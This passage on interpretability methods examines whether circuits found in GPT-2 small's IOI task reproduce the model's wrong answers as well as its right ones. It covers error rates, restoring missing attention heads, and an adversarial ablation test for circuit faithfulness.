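A circuit can also score well in a keep-only test and still leave out part of the explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* checked whether circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. On IOI, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows the results for the hand-built circuit and a much larger one, with 6,498 connections, found by an automated search.

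| Circuit | Replacement | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Hand-built | ABC prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Hand-built | Optimal | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |
| Automated | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Automated | ABC prompt | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Automated | Optimal | 0.985 | 99.8% | 44.0% |

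When averages or fitted constants replace everything outside the hand-built circuit, the circuit gives the right answer on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong. It does the task better than the model, which is a defect in an explanation of the model.

With activations from ABC prompts, the circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors, but this is probably not a better match than with averages, because the circuit also gets about 8.8% of the prompts that the model gets right wrong. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would reproduce about 360 of the model's errors and add about 8,700 new ones, so only about 4% of its errors would be the model's. With averages, it would reproduce about 130 and add about 500, so 21% would be the model's. Activations from other prompts seem to disturb the circuit enough to flip many answers, including on some prompts that the model also gets wrong.

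#### Why a low loss doesn't prevent this

A search that matches the model's predictions should in principle reproduce its errors too, but missing them adds very little to the average loss. Suppose the model gives the wrong name a probability of 0.55 and the right name 0.45, and the circuit reverses these figures. The KL divergence on that prompt is 0.02 nats. If this happened on all 884 prompts, the average over 100,000 prompts would rise by less than 0.0002 nats. When a search penalises every extra connection, keeping one that only matters for these errors therefore has almost no benefit. The constants in optimal ablation minimise the same average, which may be why the hand-built circuit reproduced the fewest errors with them.

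Giving errors more weight helped only partly. When the researchers made errors count for half the loss in an ACDC search, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them, up from 9.3%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The rarity of errors also can't be the whole explanation. On a set of difficult science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find circuits in Gemma 2 2B, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

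Some of the difference arises because models tend to make errors on prompts where the leading answers score almost equally, so a small disturbance can change the answer. The researchers therefore compared errors with right answers that had a similarly small margin. In one test on Llama-3.1 8B, this lowered agreement on right answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. On IOI, the circuits still reproduced right answers better than errors after this correction.

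#### Restoring the missing heads

The clearest evidence that the hand-built circuit is incomplete comes from adding heads back. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used a search to choose 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions and restored them. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the full model got wrong, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding similar random sets of heads reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, and shifting all the circuit's outputs towards the giver's name reproduced 20.4%, so the gain wasn't just a general bias towards wrong answers.

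Much of the missing influence came from the object in the sentence. The restored heads carry information about the object to the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the name movers towards the wrong name. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit switched back to the right answer when the restored heads received the word "snack" instead of the original object. When the researchers repeated this with the S-Inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

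Averaging over prompts with different objects deletes this information. That makes the circuit more accurate, because the object does not affect who receives it. Leaving the information out is reasonable if the aim is to explain how GPT-2 small can find the right name, but it leaves a gap in any explanation of what the model does on each prompt. Neither an average lead nor an average loss is likely to reveal that gap. The paper recommends reporting agreement separately for the prompts that the model gets right and wrong, along with the size of the circuit and the replacement used.

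### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

Another problem with ablating everything outside a circuit is that the effects of important components can cancel. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the right answer's lead, and two components outside it contribute 4 and −4. The full model's lead is 3. Ablating both outside components leaves the lead at 3, so the circuit gets a perfect score. But ablating only the component that contributes 4 reduces the lead to −1 and flips the answer. A search over thousands of components can find many such combinations, and it will favour them if they allow a smaller circuit.

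One researcher, responding to the findings on weight-sparse circuits, proposed an adversarial version of the test for this reason:

1. The experimenter chooses which components to keep.
2. An optimiser chooses which of the others to ablate and which to leave running, looking for the combination that raises the loss most.
3. The circuit passes if the loss stays low even then.

In the example, the optimiser would ablate the component that contributes 4 and leave the other running, which would expose the omission. A version that takes less compute ablates random subsets of the outside components instead. The proposal also requires the optimiser to ablate the same combination of components for every prompt in a batch. If the combination could vary by prompt, the optimiser could combine small random effects to make even a faithful circuit fail.

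The test may still treat different kinds of cancellation differently, and sometimes it should. If the component that contributes −4 does so only in response to the other, as head 10.7 responds to the name movers, ablating the component it responds to also removes the −4. The lead then stays at 3, and the circuit passes. If the two components work independently, the circuit fails, which is the right result if the aim is to explain everything that influences the answer.

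The optimiser chooses which components to ablate, but the experimenter still has to choose the replacement values. If these are zeros or averages, the optimiser might raise the loss by finding a combination of ablations that creates an especially misleading internal state. Failing with zeros but passing with fitted constants may therefore be weaker evidence against a circuit than failing with both.
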